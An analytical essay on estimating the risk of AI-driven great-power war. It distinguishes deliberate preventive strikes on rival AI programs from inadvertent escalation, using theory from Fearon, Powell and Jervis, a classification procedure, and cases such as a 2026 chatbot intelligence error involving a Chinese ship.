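# Separating deliberate preventive war from inadvertent escalation in estimates of AI-driven conflict

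## Two ways AI could lead to war between great powers

AI could help start a war between great powers in at least two ways. On the deliberate pathway, a government attacks a rival's AI program to prevent a shift in power that it fears. On the inadvertent pathway, neither side initially chooses war, but military AI contributes to an error, misperception or unintended provocation that leads to it. Two hypothetical cases involving countries A and B illustrate the difference.

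In the data-centre case, A's intelligence service correctly reports that B is about eight months from building an AI system that would give B a lasting military lead. Nobody in A's cabinet thinks B is planning an attack. B's ambassador offers a treaty promising restraint. A's cabinet debates the offer for a week, concludes that no later government in B would have a reason to honour it, and orders missile strikes on B's data centres. B retaliates and the war spreads.

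In the strait case, B holds a naval exercise near a disputed strait. An AI system that A uses to sort satellite images mislabels the loading of practice missiles as preparation for a launch. A's regional commander jams B's coastal radars as a precaution. B's officers mistake the jamming for the start of an attack and fire first, although neither government wanted a war.

Giving both governments accurate information would have prevented the conflict in the strait case. It would have changed nothing in the data-centre case, because A's cabinet already understood the situation.

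### Terms for starting and widening a war

A's strike on the data centres begins a preventive war, which a state starts to avoid facing a stronger rival later, although the rival is not about to attack. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the usual small-scale example of this motive. B's first shot in the strait is a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike, as Israel believed of Egypt in 1967. Both have a defensive purpose, but the feared threat is months or years away in the first case and hours or days away in the second. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the run-up to one state's development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though a war fought over a coming shift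 in power is preventive in the sense used here.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) is a study that Forrest Morgan and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force at RAND, an American policy research organisation. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. What counts as a threshold therefore depends partly on how the opponent sees it. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one target for practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

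In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold in the hope of gaining by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory. The RAND study's main example is Korea in 1950, when United Nations forces drove north and brought China into the war. Later work in Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel. Historians had long thought the trigger was the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border far to the north. Accidental escalation results from something leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorized action. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

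These labels apply to single acts, while the two pathways describe how a whole war began, so the shared vocabulary can be confusing. A war on the inadvertent pathway can contain inadvertent escalation (A's jamming), accidental escalation, and deliberate acts (B's decision to fire). RAND treats its categories as ideal types that mix in practice, and notes that deliberate escalation based on a false report resembles an accident. The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 fits that description. Two American destroyers fought for hours against an attack that never took place, and the United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnam.

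The fullest treatment of inadvertent escalation is the political scientist Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), which examined how a conventional war in Europe might have turned nuclear without a mindless accident or a preference for nuclear war. As RAND summarises the argument, NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. This would have weakened both Moscow's early warning and its means of retaliation, and Moscow might have used nuclear weapons while it still could. Posen's earlier article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), urged leaders on both sides to recognise such pressures and guard against them. Posen's scenario starts with a war already under way, so it is better evidence for how an AI-related clash might grow than for how often one would begin.

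### Why a government might choose war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops well-informed, rational leaders from finding one. Part of the answer is the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength. It can offer generous terms today, but the declining state foresees that its rival will be able to demand more later and that no court or police force can enforce the original terms.

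A simple calculation, based on the model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why a declining state might attack a rising one. Suppose the two states are contesting a prize, war would destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, so the declining state can expect 60 per cent of the surviving four fifths, or 48 per cent of the original prize, if it fights now. If it waits and the rising state's chance climbs to 80 per cent, the rising state could expect 64 per cent from fighting and will accept nothing less. That leaves at most 36 per cent for the declining state, which does better to attack at once. If the rising state's chance climbed only to 60 per cent, waiting would leave the declining state with 52 per cent, and peace would hold.

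In general, when both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. With a fifth destroyed, the tipping point is a rise of 25 percentage points. With half or more destroyed, no shift in power is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points. For nuclear-armed states this is the crux. A preventive attack makes sense in the model only if leaders believe they can keep the war cheap, for instance by confining it to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on the relative ease of sabotage in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole AI dominance.

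In this account, war can start without either side making a mistake. In Fearon's version, the two governments agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's motives. The declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. More dialogue about intentions does not reduce that fear, but slowing or shrinking the shift in power does. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let a rival make compensating gains.

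Real cases are harder to classify. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and nothing could have held Russia to a promise of restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But at the start of the crisis, they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made German leaders much more willing to gamble, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

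The commitment problem also applies to preemptive attacks. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. Powell traces this to the same mechanism as preventive war, since a state that keeps talking instead of striking lets its opponent gain the advantage of striking first. The theory therefore applies to inadvertent escalation as well as deliberate war. In the strait case, it helps explain why B's officers fired at once instead of waiting for a second report.

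### Why two governments might stumble into war

The inadvertent pathway depends more on the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains that much of what a state does to make itself safer has the side effect of making other states less safe. Before 1914, Britain kept a large navy to protect its shipping lanes. The same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, but British leaders tended to overlook this while complaining about the threat from Germany's new fleet. Military AI can also serve both defense and attack. If state A trains a system to track state B's missile launchers so that B can't surprise it, B has to consider that A could use the same system to destroy them.

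The security dilemma becomes more dangerous the more a state would suffer from misjudging a threat. Jervis observes that a country that could survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace, whereas a very vulnerable one may attack at slight provocation. Military AI reduces a state's room for error if it shortens the time for decision or exposes forces that used to be hidden.

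Fearon objects that mutual insecurity does not explain war. If a state fails to foresee that its arms will provoke an attack, the problem is miscalculation, and we still need to explain why the two governments did not talk it through. The RAND study has a partial answer. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal that it would enter the Korean War, but the signal was too subtle for Washington to grasp, and Beijing did not realise that it had failed. States also have reason to keep quiet about their weaknesses. No Soviet leader could have said, as an American scholar could, that a conventional war might expose the Soviet nuclear deterrent. This answer explains dangerous misunderstandings better than it explains wars, and *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

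In standard accounts of the security dilemma, states distrust each other because they cannot see each other's motives or because those motives may change. Under the commitment problem, states may fight even when they fully understand each other's motives. This is the most basic difference between the theories, and most of the practical differences between the pathways come from it.

### From theory to a probability

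Neither theory gives a probability of war. Estimating one requires a conflict model, which is a set of explicit assumptions that yields the probability of war over a stated period. A yes-or-no prediction would be overconfident. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient. He argues that any sufficient explanation must attribute the outbreak partly to chance, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

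Models of this kind usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 3 of 60 past crises of some type ended in war, the base rate is 5 per cent. Analysts disagree about which reference class to use. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who finds that preventive considerations are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. An analyst who follows Taylor will get a far higher figure for preventive war than one who follows Levy.

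A hazard is the rate at which an event is expected per year, given that it has not yet happened. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to a probability of about 9.6 per cent over ten years. A hazard can also change over time, for example if a government that fears a rival's AI program sees only a short period in which a strike would still help.

Many people will want a single estimate for AI-driven war that combines deliberate preventive war and inadvertent escalation. Estimating the two separately takes more work and is worthwhile only if three claims are true.

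The two pathways need different evidence. For deliberate preventive war, the evidence concerns what leaders believe about a rival's program and what they would lose by stopping it, a point Karl Mueller makes in a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Fear that a rival is close to AGI could prompt preventive action even if AGI could never deliver a disarming first strike. For inadvertent escalation, the evidence concerns how military AI systems fail, how fast commanders act on their output, and how the other side interprets the resulting actions.

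Another claim is that the two cases have different base rates. For the data-centre case, the relevant history is of states that feared a rival's future strength and either attacked or held back. For the strait case, it is false alarms and near misses that could have led to war if someone had not stopped or corrected them.

The remaining claim is that the pathways call for different interventions. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and tighter control of forces against accidents, but warns that steps to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely. The speed of AI development could pose a similar trade-off. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI, when states are most likely to misjudge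 each other. In Powell's model, however, large and rapid shifts in power are what make a preventive attack rational. If both are right, a faster race would lower the risk of inadvertent escalation but raise the risk of preventive war.

### Wars of opportunity

AI could also affect the chance of war in ways other than these two. It could lower the chance, for example by improving prediction and reducing misunderstandings, as Kreps suggests AGI might. It could also give one state such an advantage that the state starts a war because it now expects to win. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones would let a country subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. They also describe a "strategic monopoly", a greater advantage that would upset the nuclear balance as well.

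In a war of opportunity, a state that AI has strengthened chooses to attack after the balance of power has shifted in its favor. Such a war is deliberate, so it is not inadvertent escalation, and it is not preventive because a preventive attacker strikes before the shift to avoid falling behind. A model should therefore estimate wars of opportunity separately. If it counts them as preventive wars, it will combine attacks driven by fear with attacks driven by ambition, and measures that reassure the weaker side will seem to reduce the risk of both when they only address the first.

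The right size for the entry depends heavily on nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to make a reliable disarming strike possible or to provide a perfect defence, so even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This argument is about invading the peer itself, and it is less reassuring about a war over a third country, where the stronger state might wrongly expect its rival to back down.

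## How to decide which pathway a crisis belongs to

A model that has separate entries for preventive war, inadvertent war and wars of opportunity needs a rule for placing each case, whether the case is a real incident or an invented scenario. Four questions, asked in order, will sort most cases:

1. Did a government authorize the first use of force?
2. Was its aim to stop a rival's AI program?
3. Did it expect war and accept it?
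4. Would it have acted had it known the facts?

If no government authorized the first use of force, as when a drone malfunctions or a commander disobeys orders, the war belongs on the inadvertent pathway if military AI played a part, and outside any estimate of AI-driven war if it did not. The first use of force is the first act that caused physical harm, seized property or looked to the other side's officers like an attack. Authorization means that the political leadership, or someone acting for it, approved the particular operation. A standing rule that lets commanders defend themselves is not enough. In the strait case, the first use of force could be A's jamming or B's first shot, but the classification is the same either way because neither government ordered either one.

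If a government did authorize the force, the other three answers decide the result.

| Aim was to stop a rival's AI program | Expected and accepted war | Would have acted knowing the facts | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Deliberate |
| Yes | Yes | No | Deliberate, with a note of the false belief; hybrid if military AI produced the belief |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Hybrid |
| No | Yes | Yes | Neither pathway, unless the government was forestalling a real attack |
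| No | Yes | No | Inadvertent if military AI contributed to the mistake, otherwise neither |
| No | No | Yes or no | Inadvertent if military AI contributed, otherwise neither |

A government counts as aiming to stop an AI program if it attacks because of the future power the program might bring, and not merely because the target contains computers. It counts as expecting and accepting war if its leaders think war is at least as likely as not and go ahead anyway. This 50% cut-off is a convention, and a forecaster who prefers another should state it.

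"The facts" means what was true of the rival at the time of the decision, such as what it was building or whether it was about to attack. It does not include how the war turned out. Nearly every government that loses a war would have stayed out of it had it known the result, so a test that counted the outcome would make almost all wars look inadvertent.

The question about facts comes last because governments also choose war based on bad information. If it came first, every preventive war based on poor intelligence would be grouped with crises caused by false radar warnings.

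### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a near miss between the United States and China in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on September 18. The incident is a good test of the procedure because US forces made real preparations based on a chatbot's mistake.

The incident happened in the spring, during the US war with Iran. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly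 Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had generated it, and called off the boarding.

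All of this comes from unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints CNN's account of who said what. Four people familiar with the episode described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air. Only one person called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The preparations are therefore fairly well supported for a story based on unnamed sources, but the claim that war was close is one insider's opinion.

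News accounts differ on who caught the error and who made it. CNN reported that officials found the problem when they examined a report the analyst had written. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, which looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, attributes the misidentification to the chatbot in the body of the article and to the analyst in the summary line.

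This matters for estimates of the inadvertent pathway. In CNN's version, the analyst and the commanders who received the report all missed the mistake, and other officials caught it in a late review. If the analyst had caught it, the case would be evidence that people who use chatbots check the output. A forecaster should follow CNN's version and count all these articles as one source, because they all depend on the same four people.

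Official sources add little evidence. On the day the story appeared, the Pentagon said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators then asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. An inspector general's findings could change the record, so the entry for this case should be dated.

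Suppose the boarding had gone ahead on Washington's orders and led to war. A government would have authorized the first use of force, but its aim would have been to stop nuclear weapons components, which rules out the deliberate pathway. The reported preparations were for boarding one ship, not for fighting China, so Washington neither expected nor accepted war. Because a chatbot supplied the false claim about the cargo, the war would belong on the inadvertent pathway.

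Answering the last question usually requires guessing what leaders would have done. In this case, the record almost settles it, because officials learned the facts and stopped.

A war can be inadvertent even if it starts with an operation that a government planned and approved, because an order to board a ship is not a decision to go to war. If the cargo was harmless, Beijing could have quickly learned that from the shipper. Chinese leaders would then have known that armed Americans had seized a Chinese ship on a false charge, and they might well have concluded that the charge was a pretext. Suppose they sent warships to protect the next vessel, with permission to fire, and another boarding party arrived. By then both governments would have authorized force, even though neither had chosen war at the outset.

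A crisis can belong to the inadvertent pathway even if no machine acts on its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the language model nearly misled the United States while under direct human supervision. People made the decisions throughout, but they were using faulty information. The question about authorization therefore cannot settle a case by itself.

War would have been far from certain even if the boarding had happened. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which is well short of war. In a similar case in 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. China protested, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. The 2026 incident belongs in the record as a near miss on the inadvertent pathway, with no judgment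 on how likely it was to end in war. The *Yinhe* affair should be left out because no AI contributed to it, although it shows that human analysts can make the same mistake.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

The target of Iran's drone strikes of March 1, 2026 seems to fit the deliberate pathway, but the motive does not. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the drones damaged three data centres in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The strikes also interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused further water damage. Iran launched the drones in response to Operation Epic Fury, the US military operation against it.

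Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. This explanation warrants some caution because Iran was at war and had an interest in presenting a commercial building as a military target, and because it covers only one of the three sites. But it is the only motive that Brookings reports, and it has nothing to do with preventing the United States from reaching AGI.

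Strictly, the procedure does not apply here, because the drones were not the first use of force in the war. Nor does it apply to another incident cited in the senators' letter, a US strike at Minab in Iran in which an AI targeting system reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. An error like that can kill people and widen a war, but this one did not start the war.

Suppose, though, that the drone strikes had opened the war. The Revolutionary Guards are part of the Iranian state, so the force was authorized, but its aim was not to stop an AI program. Iran was ready to fight, and there is no sign that it attacked because of a factual mistake. The war would therefore belong to neither pathway.

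A forecaster who counted attacks on data centres in the news would record the Gulf strikes as three attacks on AI infrastructure, when the correct number of preventive attacks on a rival's AI program is zero. The strikes are still useful as evidence about how costly a preventive attack might look to a government considering one. In Powell's model, the expected cost of war determines whether such an attack is rational. Brookings notes that data centres are costly to conceal, and that an attacker can take a large computing cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators.

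Future cases in the same region may be harder to sort. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centres for the most advanced AI models. A single site could end up both training such models and serving US forces. If someone attacked it, the forecaster should ask whether the attacker would have hit a site that did only the military work. If so, the AI program made no difference and the attack is an ordinary act of war. If not, the aim was to stop the AI program, even though the site was in a third country.

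### False beliefs, preemption and sabotage

Iraq in 2003 is the best-known case of a preventive war fought over a false belief. The US government argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and found no militarily significant stockpiles. Historians still argue about how much the weapons mattered compared with other motives. If the stated aim was the real one, the war closely resembles an attack on an AI program that turns out to be much less advanced than the attacker feared.

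When a government chooses war because of a false belief, the rule is to record the war as deliberate and note the belief. The United States planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq well in advance. Congress voted on the use of force five months beforehand, and the military spent longer than that preparing. Better information was also available. United Nations inspectors were in the country, and in early March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Explaining the war therefore means asking why leaders believed what they did and why they thought waiting was too dangerous, which are questions a forecaster studies on the deliberate pathway. Excluding such cases would also distort the history, since governments considering preventive attacks (strikes on nuclear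 programs are the usual reference class) rarely know for certain what their rival is building.

Iraq also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a leader would still have gone to war knowing the facts. In December 2008, ABC News asked President George W. Bush whether there would have been a war had he known that Iraq lacked weapons of mass destruction, and he replied that it was hard to speculate. If the person who made the decision found the question hard, a forecaster should not base a classification on a confident guess about the answer.

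The rule changes if military AI produced the false belief. The chatbot in the ship incident could instead have misread intelligence about a Chinese data centre and reported that a decisive AI system was weeks from completion. If Washington had then bombed the site, it would have chosen war to stop an AI program, but because of the same kind of error that nearly led to the boarding. To estimate the probability of such a hybrid case, a forecaster would need to know how leaders respond to a feared shift in power, how often AI tools make such errors, and how often reviewers catch them.

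Preemption calls for a different approach, because a government that attacks to prevent an attack is reacting to what it thinks the other side has decided. The forecaster should find out whether the other side had in fact decided to attack.

If a government preempts an attack that was not in fact coming, and military AI helped create the fear of it, the war is inadvertent. The preempting government expected and accepted war, but only because it believed war was coming anyway. One example is a false launch warning that leads to a real launch. Another is a crisis in which each side correctly sees the other's forces getting ready, but AI has cut decision time so much that neither can wait to find out why.

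If one government really had planned an attack, the war is classified by that government's decision. In the data-centre case, suppose that B learns of A's strike plan the night before and destroys A's bombers on the ground. B fires first to save its own forces, but the war happens because A had decided to attack B's AI program, so it belongs on the deliberate pathway. A forecaster who looked only at who fired first would fail to count a clear case of preventive war.

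Sabotage is hard to classify because a government can want to stop an AI program without wanting a war. Suppose country A plants malicious software in the cooling controls of country B's largest data centre to ruin a training run. A's leaders expect B to lose four months and to complain. But the power and cooling equipment also serves a military command post, which goes offline, and B's generals mistake this for the first move of an invasion. The resulting war is a hybrid case. A's decision to sabotage belongs with the evidence on deliberate attacks, and B's misreading of the sabotage belongs with the evidence on inadvertent war. A later calculation can combine the two parts.

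If A's leaders thought war was the likely result and ordered the sabotage anyway, the war is deliberate, however small the first act was. The line between deliberate and inadvertent war can be fine, as Germany's gamble in 1914 shows. A government that takes a similar gamble over a rival's AI program should count as accepting war if it thought war was at least as likely as not. If it thought war was less likely than that, the case is a hybrid.

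Hybrids of this type may prove common. MAIM, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, relies on the threat of sabotage that stays limited. If states adopted such a regime, they would have many chances to misjudge how a rival would interpret a particular operation. Open strikes meant to start a war might be rarer than these misjudgments.

In general, a forecaster should record a case as a hybrid when estimating it properly would require evidence from both pathways, not when the case is merely unclear. If nobody knows whether a government bombed a data centre to stop a training run or to cut off military communications, the attack still had a definite motive. The forecaster should therefore record probabilities, such as 70 per cent deliberate and 30 per cent neither. Calling the case a hybrid would suggest that the war needed two causes when it may have had only one, and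 the label would still be wrong if archives later revealed the motive.

### Whether the line is arbitrary

A sceptic could object that all wars mix choice and error, since someone always gives an order and has nearly always misjudged the enemy. RAND's ideal types and Gartzke's coin toss both lend this some support. On this view, forecasters can draw the line between deliberate and inadvertent war wherever they choose.

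The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the line is meant to tell the forecaster what evidence to look for and what measures might help, not to separate pure choice from pure error. For the ship incident, a forecaster wants to know how often chatbots misread intelligence and how often a reviewer notices in time, and an obvious remedy is an independent check before any operation starts. None of this matters in the data-centre case, because A's intelligence was correct. There, the forecaster needs evidence of how A judges B's future strength and the likely losses from a war, and a remedy has to slow or shrink the shift in power. The evidence and remedies differ even though the war in the strait involved choices and the cabinet in the data-centre case may have made errors.

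This reply works better for evidence than for choosing measures. Inspections supply facts, which one would expect to help on the inadvertent pathway, but inspections that the attacker trusted might also have prevented an attack that counts as deliberate, like the invasion of Iraq. A hotline that does nothing to deter a planned strike could still stop a sabotage operation from growing into a war. A forecaster should therefore keep the answers to all four questions alongside the final label, because the answer about the facts shows whether better information might have helped, whichever pathway the case is on.

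A more practical version of the objection is that two careful people may sort the same case differently, because what leaders expected is often private and historians can disagree about it for a century. A forecaster can measure this problem by having two people sort the cases separately and comparing the results. Suppose that out of 20 cases they agree that 6 are deliberate and 10 are inadvertent, and disagree about 4. The deliberate share then lies between 30 and 50 per cent. If the forecast is much the same at both ends of that range, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it isn't, the forecaster should publish the range and list the four disputed cases so that readers can sort them for themselves.

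## Estimating the chance of a deliberate strike on a rival's AI program

In the data-centre case, A's cabinet had to weigh what its strikes would prevent against the war they might start. A leader who reasons this way will strike if

q · s · L > C + r · W

The left side is the expected benefit of a strike. q is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, s is the share of that chance that a strike would remove, and L is the loss the leader fears from the rival's dominance. The right side is the expected loss from a strike. C is the loss from the operation and any limited retaliation, r is the chance that the strike sets off a major war, and W is the loss from that war.

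L, C and W are measured on a common scale, with L set at 100. Suppose C is 5, r is 0.1 and W is 200, which means the leader considers a major war twice as bad as the rival's dominance. The expected harm from a strike is then 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25. These values and all those used with the inequality below are illustrative.

If the rival's program looks weak (q = 0.2) and hard to damage (s = 0.3), the expected benefit of a strike is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, and the leader holds back. If the program looks strong (q = 0.8) and easy to damage (s = 0.7), the expected benefit is 56, and the leader strikes despite fearing war just as much as in the first case.

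At these costs, a strike makes sense only if q × s exceeds 0.25. The leader would have to put q above 83 per cent for a strike that would remove 30 per cent of the danger, but only above about 36 per cent for one that would remove 70 per cent. The risk of escalation affects the total cost much more than the cost of the operation does. Doubling C raises the total from 25 to 30, while doubling r raises it to 45.

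For two nuclear powers, a W of 200 is probably far too low. If W is 2,000, the expected loss from a strike is 205, which exceeds the maximum possible benefit of 100. Even if the rival were certain to succeed without a strike and the strike were certain to stop it, striking would be worthwhile only if the leader put the chance of major war below 4.75 per cent. Similarly, in Powell's model, a sufficiently destructive war rules out a preventive attack however large the shift in power.

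The r in the inequality refers to major war, meaning fighting that spreads well beyond the strike and the first retaliation. A missile strike on a rival's territory is already armed conflict, so a leader who orders one has accepted war in the sense used for sorting cases, even if that leader thinks major war is unlikely. Covert sabotage that unexpectedly grows into war remains a hybrid case.

### What makes a strike more attractive

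In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask how governments would react. They name four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. RAND later published a version of this working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

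The expected shift determines q and L. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the paper's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a trailing country may feel it has time to catch up.

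Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Keeping leaders ignorant of what AI could do seems irresponsible, but convincing them that it is immensely powerful may make them more willing to attack over it. Because q is a belief, a persuasive briefing can raise it even if the rival's program hasn't changed.

The speed of the shift also matters because a leader can wait, an option the inequality leaves out. Suppose A's intelligence service thinks B's program is equally likely to be a dead end or to have an 80 per cent chance of giving B a decisive advantage, so q is 0.4. With s at 0.7, striking now brings a benefit of 28 and a loss of 25, for a net gain of 3. Waiting to learn which is true is worth much more, 15.5 on average, because half the time A would find that the threat is real and strike for a net gain of 31, and half the time it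 would avoid a pointless attack.

Now suppose that B will meanwhile copy its models to many sites, so that a later strike would remove only 30 per cent of the danger. The benefit of striking late falls to 24, which is less than the cost, so waiting is worth nothing. Because A believes a strike will soon stop working, it strikes now for a net gain of 3, even though its analysts think B's program may well be a dead end.

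Leaders have options other than bombing or doing nothing, and *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies the preventive actions a state might take against an opponent's AI development. The effectiveness and cost of each action determine s, C and r, so the inequality needs a separate calculation for each one. The table below shows the expected benefit minus the expected cost for three of these actions, with L at 100 and W at 200.

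| Action | s | C | r | Net at q = 0.2 | Net at q = 0.5 | Net at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of a training run | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Open cyberattack on power and cooling | 0.25 | 2 | 0.04 | −5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | −15 | 0 | 15 |

With q at 0.2, the leader's best choice is to do nothing. At 0.5, a cyberattack is slightly better than sabotage, and missile strikes are no better than doing nothing. At 0.8, missile strikes are the best choice. A forecaster who compares missile strikes only with inaction will overestimate how often leaders choose them, because a milder action may look good enough. Some of the risk then moves from the deliberate pathway to the hybrid cases.

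A leader's belief that conflict is inevitable changes both sides of the inequality. Burdette and Demelash include in this belief the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive coercive demands, which raises L. The belief also lowers the leader's estimate of a strike's expected cost, because only the added risk of war counts against the strike. Suppose a strike carries a 10 per cent risk of major war, but leaving the rival alone carries an 8 per cent risk of an equally bad war later, which the strike would avert. The added risk is 2 percentage points, and the expected cost falls from 25 to 9. With q and s both at 0.5, the strike previously broke even, but its expected benefit now exceeds its expected cost.

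Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The second finding is more surprising, because the usual picture, including the data-centre case, is of a state attacking because it has fallen behind.

Under this inequality, a state with AGI might be the more dangerous one, because it would know what the technology is worth, might have AI tools that could find and disable the rival's sites, and would face a rival that could not yet use AGI to reply. Suppose its q is 0.9, s is 0.7 and r is 0.05. Losing a monopoly is less frightening than falling under someone else's, so let L be 60. The benefit of striking is then about 38 and the downside is 15. For a state that has fallen behind, with q at 0.4, s at 0.5, r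 at 0.1 and L at 100, the benefit would be 20 and the downside 25.

The finding depends on how much worse off the leading state would be if its rival caught up. If parity would be tolerable and L is only 20, a strike would also do the leading state more harm than good. Burdette and Demelash reason from scenarios, not counts of past attacks, so their paper is better evidence of which kind of attack is more likely than of how likely either is. A forecaster should still watch both sides of the race, since the government with the stronger program may be the one considering a strike.

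### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of preventive attacks can keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that a state that alone built superintelligence would either control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable and would be able to intervene, with options ranging from quietly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. A government that understood this would expect a bid for dominance to fail and would not make one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but want states to make the arrangement more stable.

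In terms of the inequality, MAIM assumes that q and L are high for anyone watching a rival race ahead, and that sabotage is effective enough, and its drawbacks small enough, to make the left side larger. Deterrence works only if the potential saboteur would act. Showing that the inequality fails therefore gives some reassurance about preventive war, but it also shows that MAIM would not deter anyone.

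*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by three RAND researchers, criticises the proposal. One of the three returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that the basic threat is not credible. It objects that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

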